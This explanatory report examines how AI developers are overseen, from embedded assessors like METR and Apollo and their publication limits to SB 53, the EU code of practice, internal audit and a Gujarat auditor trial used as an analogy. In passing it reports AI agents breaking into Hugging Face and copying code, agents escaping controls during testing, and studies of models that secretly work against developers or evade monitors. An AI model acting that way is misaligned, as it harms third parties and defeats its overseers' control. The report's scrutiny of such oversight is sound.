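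Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a US House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the centre or change its purpose just by announcing it. It wouldn't by itself give the centre's staff access to a developer that refused them.

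## Outside examiners and duties set by law

Most outside examiners of AI developers are invited by the developer. Accountants have long worked in a similar position. A company chooses and pays the firm that audits its books and can switch firms the next year, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. If a client is worth $100,000 in future fees and half of all clients drop an auditor who fails them, an honest failing report costs the auditor $50,000 on average, while a false pass mostly harms other people.

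### A trial with 473 factories

Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They divided 473 plants at random. In one group, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system:

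- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technical staff went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is consistent with auditors inventing numbers.

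Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The trial tested the changes together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Random assignment removes an auditor's fear of losing a client, but the auditor could still save a day's work by making up the readings, and only the repeat measurements would reveal that. The plants also had a reason to care about an accurate report, because the regulator could punish them or even close them.

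### Anthropic lets METR in

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A month later Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

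METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the bottom tier, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish. Such a requirement matters because a developer could use it to block unfavourable reviews. If three reviews out of ten were unfavourable and the developer blocked them, readers would see only the seven good ones and might conclude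 that all was well. They could guess that some were missing only if they knew that ten reviews had taken place.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

### OpenAI's November pilot

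On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced its own pilot with four organisations that study AI models. Mowshowitz reproduces many of the terms, which differ a good deal between the organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Access to staff | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six researchers spend four months on whether models secretly work against their developers | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, with redactions |
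| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is still under discussion | On terms agreed with OpenAI | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
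| Goodfire | Uses tools that analyse a model's inner workings to monitor training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Some lessons; the main audience is OpenAI itself |

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI agreed not to hide data just because they were unfavourable. It can also redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can then explain how much the redactions weaken the published case.

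Apollo faces a further restriction on publishing what staff say in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that managers cut the three-week test in the release example to twelve days. Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way, perhaps from test logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, which has some value, but not what the engineer had said.

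Critics compared the pilot with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

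OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them "deep access" to the tools and models that mattered most for checking its safety claims.

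Both sides have a point. Access to training records and unfinished models is more than most outside testers have had, but an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without an approved list. The complaint is partly that Altman promised more, and OpenAI could have called this a limited pilot from the start.

What outside assessors examine may matter more than how much access they get. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. So in week two of the release example, no assessor would be responsible for noticing the unfinished test. Transluce may come closer to this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to examine how test results affect release decisions.

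### How the assessors compare with Gujarat's auditors

Developers still choose their own examiners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, so assigning examiners at random would be difficult for now. Even so, a public body could choose from those few, or at least require developers to explain why they had rejected one.

METR comes closer to the Gujarat reforms on pay, because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But developers supply its access to models and the computing credits it uses to run them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR can therefore still need a developer's permission to carry out an evaluation.

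OpenAI's general terms let other outside testers accept money or subsidised computing that does not depend on their results, according to a summary by the marketing site Stan Ventures. Those terms remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester may still hope for another contract. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal could show that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an impartial examiner to assess a possible future buyer.

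Repeat measurements are the part furthest from being in place. METR spent 11 weeks examining how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, and concluded in November that progress was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other researchers therefore can't check the estimate properly and have to trust METR's judgement.

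Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was causing the speed-up would have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said this project had begun before the embedded assessments and was separate from them. His reason for not publishing the details is reasonable, but a second examiner could still check the analysis by repeating it under the same confidentiality rules.

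Redactions vary from one project to another. METR examined the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, however, the investigators said in a statement published by Redwood Research that OpenAI had redacted important information and that the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe it. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They may have thought those changes improved the report, but Gujarat's regulator would have worried about an auditor who changed a report's tone at a factory's request.

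Still, invited examiners do find problems. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents in March 2026, and METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI in October. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and, in its updated review, anticipated that Anthropic would change the public version. But as with the flaws that the American centre found in ChatGPT Agent, none of these findings is known to have threatened a launch.

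### When a promise becomes a duty

A law can oblige a developer to keep its safety promises and to accept examiners it wouldn't have invited. Four sets of rules now do some of this, or soon will:

| Rules | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
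| Illinois | Annual audits | 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks, assign responsibility for them, provide enough resources | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. METR quotes the law as requiring them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that broke its framework used to risk embarrassment, but the state's attorney general can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

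In the release example, that penalty is small. If the framework requires the three-week test and waiting costs $100 million, a company that cared only about money would skip the test even if it were certain to pay the full fine. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation wouldn't change that decision, but the European fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide sales might. The American laws therefore have to work mostly through publicity and employees who don't want to break the law.

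The developer could also change the framework. Under SB 53, it would then have 30 days to publish a material change and explain the reasons. A developer that shortened the test to twelve days might not have to tell the public until after the launch.

The incident rules also have a gap. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But the statute's category for loss of control covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and copied code without hurting anyone, so the attack probably fell outside that category. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but it has exceptions for some kinds of testing, and lawyers could argue about whether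 it applied.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to act. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection doesn't cover reports to researchers outside the company, so an employee who wants to raise a concern with METR or Redwood has to rely on the developer's permission. The three dismissed researchers had asked OpenAI to clarify its rules on this.

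Illinois' audits could fill some of these gaps, depending on who selects the auditors. If developers choose and pay them, Illinois will have the same arrangement that Gujarat had, where auditors chosen and paid by industrial plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded a pollution limit when 59 per cent did.

### What the European code asks of a company's structure

The European code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that follows it has an accepted way to show that it obeys the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code deals directly with how a company is organised, which the American laws mostly leave to the company.

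Signatories have to state who oversees serious risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who checks that the whole system works. They also have to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A team like Superalignment, which never received the computing power it was promised, could cite this rule. "Enough" is vague, but a regulator can at least ask how much the team requested and how much it got.

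The code presumes that a company has assigned responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors serious risks isn't also in charge of research or product development. OpenAI may not meet this condition, because Glaese is vice-president of both research and safety. That doesn't prove a breach. OpenAI could give the monitoring role to another executive, or argue that a different structure meets the same aim. But it would have to explain its choice to a regulator, which it didn't have to do for its internal reorganisations in 2024 and 2025.

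### Internal audit

The code's last role, checking that the whole system functions, comes from a model that banks and other large companies call the *three lines of defence*. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, describes how AI developers could use it. The first line is the staff who build and run the models, and they are responsible for the risks they create. The second line, which includes risk managers and safety specialists, advises and challenges the first. The third line is *internal audit*, made up of company employees who check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs and who report to the board instead of to management.

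In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argued that internal auditors could find weak safety practices, give directors more accurate information about risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. They wouldn't decide on the launch in the release example, but a year later they might discover that managers had shortened the test before four of the last ten launches, when the board believed it had happened once. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could benefit from such a department, because its part-time members rely heavily on what managers bring them.

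Internal auditors have the access that METR's staff have to negotiate for, but they are employees, and a board that doesn't want bad news can ignore them. Schuett recommended internal audit as an established practice that developers should at least adopt, and didn't claim it would be sufficient. Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks gives his recommendation some indirect support. The lower risk they found was associated mainly with good board oversight, and directors have to be told about risks before they can oversee them.

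### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which is close to what Schuett and the European code recommend. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

The accord may still have had some effect. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its embedded assessments supported its commitments under the accord. We can't tell how much the accord added, because Altman had promised assessors 17 days earlier, in stronger terms. OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz thinks this makes the company look as if it is retreating from the stronger commitment. If so, a weak agreement can do harm by giving a company a less demanding standard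 to measure itself against.

### Changed decisions or more paperwork?

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had the framework the law required, but it didn't stop staff from resuming the tests on 7 July. The incident rules didn't produce prompt disclosure across the industry either. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other firms often revealed their agents' break-outs weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The developers' known delays of 2026 followed accidents or their own tests, and there is no public sign that a duty under SB 53 caused any of them.

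This is a short period on which to judge a law. A legal duty can also work without outsiders noticing, for example by stopping a company from dropping an inconvenient test. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. That requirement would have covered the period when OpenAI's agents escaped. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the software company AI Squared, told Fortune that such rules could give large developers a "moat" against smaller rivals, though he thought the protections might be needed anyway.

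In a second experiment in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the number of government inspections at randomly chosen plants. Those plants obeyed the limits only slightly more often. The regulator mostly punished extreme polluters, so for an ordinary offender an extra visit mostly meant more paperwork. In the audit experiment, plants had cleaned up when the reports became more accurate. Together, the results suggest that a new legal duty to file reports is likely to have little effect if nobody verifies the reports or acts on them.

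California has now sued OpenAI, though under older laws. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has tested either account.

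The lawsuit could cost OpenAI much more than SB 53's fines. Bonta wants a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court took away whatever a company earned by skipping a test, the company in the release example would gain nothing by launching early, as long as someone discovered the skipped test. OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. The order would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could go on testing as they do now.
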